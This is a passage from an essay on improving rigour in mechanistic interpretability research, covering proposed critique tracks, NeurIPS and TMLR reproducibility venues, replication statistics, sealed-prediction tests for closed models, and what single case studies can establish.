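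In the proposed track, reviewers would ask whether a critique is correct, addresses something central, helps future research and concerns influential work. The original authors could respond, and the conference would link the critique to the paper. Critiques would not be limited to failed reproductions. When a metaphor goes beyond the evidence, the result is usually reproducible but its interpretation is wrong.

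Schaeffer and colleagues also point out that a vague claim can't be refuted. Their example is InstaHide, a method for keeping training data private. The security researcher Nicholas Carlini complained that its designers called it private without defining privacy, so nobody could show that an attack had broken it. A refutation track works only if authors state their claims precisely.

The proposal has some weaknesses as evidence. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that they rely partly on anecdotes because little research exists on what happens to critiques after publication. Members of the team also wrote the critical side in three of the five main disputes they describe, including the one about grid cells. In that case, they say that researchers had inserted the brain-like representations into their networks, but they don't discuss Sorscher's reply that an earlier theory had predicted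 when the grids would appear. This omission illustrates why the original authors need a right to respond.

Refutations can be wrong too. Schaeffer and colleagues describe researchers who critiqued a defence against adversarial examples, then found errors in their own experiments and had to revise the critique. Reviewers would need to hold critiques to the same standards as other papers, which takes time, and some submissions would be petty or hostile. The track would also miss flawed papers that nobody considers important enough to critique.

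NeurIPS later took a related but narrower step by making the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge, which began in 2018 as a small community experiment, an official track for its December 2026 meeting in Sydney. The announcement, *MLRC 2026*, doesn't mention the proposal, so there is no evidence that one led to the other. The organisers say that careful failures to reproduce a result are as valuable as confirmations, and that the best past submissions tested specific claims in new settings instead of giving a simple verdict.

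A paper must first be accepted by TMLR, and a committee then checks that it suits the track. This gives reproductions a proper review and high visibility, though the papers appear in TMLR's proceedings, not those of NeurIPS. Reproducibility must be the main focus, so a critique that accepts the numbers and disputes only their interpretation may not fit.

More important for interpretability, NeurIPS's *Call for Reproducibility Papers* also limits submissions to those about papers published since 2025 in top machine learning conferences and journals. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* appeared on a company's website, so it seems to fall outside that scope, however many people cite it. Venues that want to catch overreach in this field would have to accept replications and critiques of influential work wherever it appeared.

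*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* proposes continuous reviewing on a shared platform, where researchers would add critiques and negative results to a paper over time, including papers published on company websites. Its success would depend on whether researchers used it, and they get much less credit for a comment than for a publication.

### Strictness and exploration

Researchers may worry that these requirements would stifle exploratory work. For example, nobody knew in advance that a model might plan its rhymes, and a reviewer who demanded five model families and a registered analysis could have prevented the discovery.

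The two main kinds of interpretability venue already leave room for exploration. The Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop (2025) invited any paper that argued convincingly that it furthered the field. For the next meeting, the organisers welcomed work at any stage because the workshop doesn't formally publish its papers (Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop, *Mech Interp Workshop @ ICML 2026*, 2026). NeurIPS has a "Concept & Feasibility" category for highly original ideas too large for one paper to validate, though reviewers still expect strong support for the claims.

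The earlier calculation also suggests that strictness works better at a later stage. Suppose that a field with a sound method tries to improve its 64% by lowering the threshold for significance from 5% to 1%. With the same amount of data, power drops from 80% to about 59%. The comparison is then:

| Policy | True findings | False findings | Share true | Studies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% threshold, no replication | 80 | 45 | 64% | 1,000 |
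| 1% threshold, no replication | 59 | 9 | 87% | 1,000 |
| 5% threshold, then replicate every positive | 64 | 2.25 | 97% | 1,125 |

Exploring freely and then replicating takes an eighth more studies than using the strict threshold, but it gives more true findings and fewer false ones. It requires somebody to carry out the replications and everyone to treat a first result as provisional until they are done.

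This argument doesn't apply to randomised baselines. With the flawed method, researchers would have 350 positive findings to replicate instead of 125, and more than three-quarters of them would be false. Running a quick baseline at the exploratory stage would save far more work than it takes. So would counting failed cases, which requires almost no effort if researchers do it as they go.

It therefore seems best to make the requirements depend on the claim. A paper that offers a hypothesis should need a baseline, where one makes sense, and an honest count of what the authors tried. A paper that claims a mechanism exists in language models generally should need several model families and an independent test. TMLR's approach makes this workable, because authors who don't want to run the extra experiments can make the smaller claim. Those authors should put the word "hypothesis" in the abstract,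 where people who cite the paper will see it.

### Models that outsiders cannot open

Independent replication is hardest for the most capable models, because companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI don't release their parameters. NeurIPS accepts that access to a closed model may be limited, but expects other researchers to have "some path to reproducing or verifying the results". It also lets authors withhold proprietary code.

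Testing an open model instead is worthwhile, but it doesn't check the original experiment. Claude 3.5 Haiku might plan its rhymes even if the open model doesn't, and evidence of planning in the open model would show that the finding is more general, not that the original experiment was sound.

A company could allow a more direct test without releasing the model. Outside researchers would write new prompts and predictions and publish them in sealed form, such as an encrypted file. The company would run the planned interventions on all the prompts and report every result, and the outsiders would then reveal their predictions. This would take some of the company's staff time and computing power. The test would catch selective reporting and labels that changed to fit the results, but not an error in the company's software. Readers would also have to trust that the company ran the experiments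 as described.

If a company refuses even this, reviewers can still ask for a weaker claim. Critics asked the same of the forest researchers who could not run the ideal controls.

### What a single case can establish

Lindsey and colleagues call their case studies existence proofs, and one good case is enough for some conclusions. A single plant that lives entirely on carbon from a fungus shows that fungi can feed plants. Similarly, one well-tested poem can refute the claim that language models never prepare for later words when choosing the next one. It would be unreasonable to reject such a paper for covering only one model.

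Researchers who try many prompts can expect to find a few explanations that are convincing but false, and the most striking may end up in the paper. Reviewers can judge this risk better if they know how many prompts the researchers tried. A test on fresh examples is better still, such as the random sample of poems that Lindsey and colleagues used.

A reviewer can then accept that the model can write towards a chosen rhyme, but ask for different evidence about how often it does so unprompted or whether other models do it.
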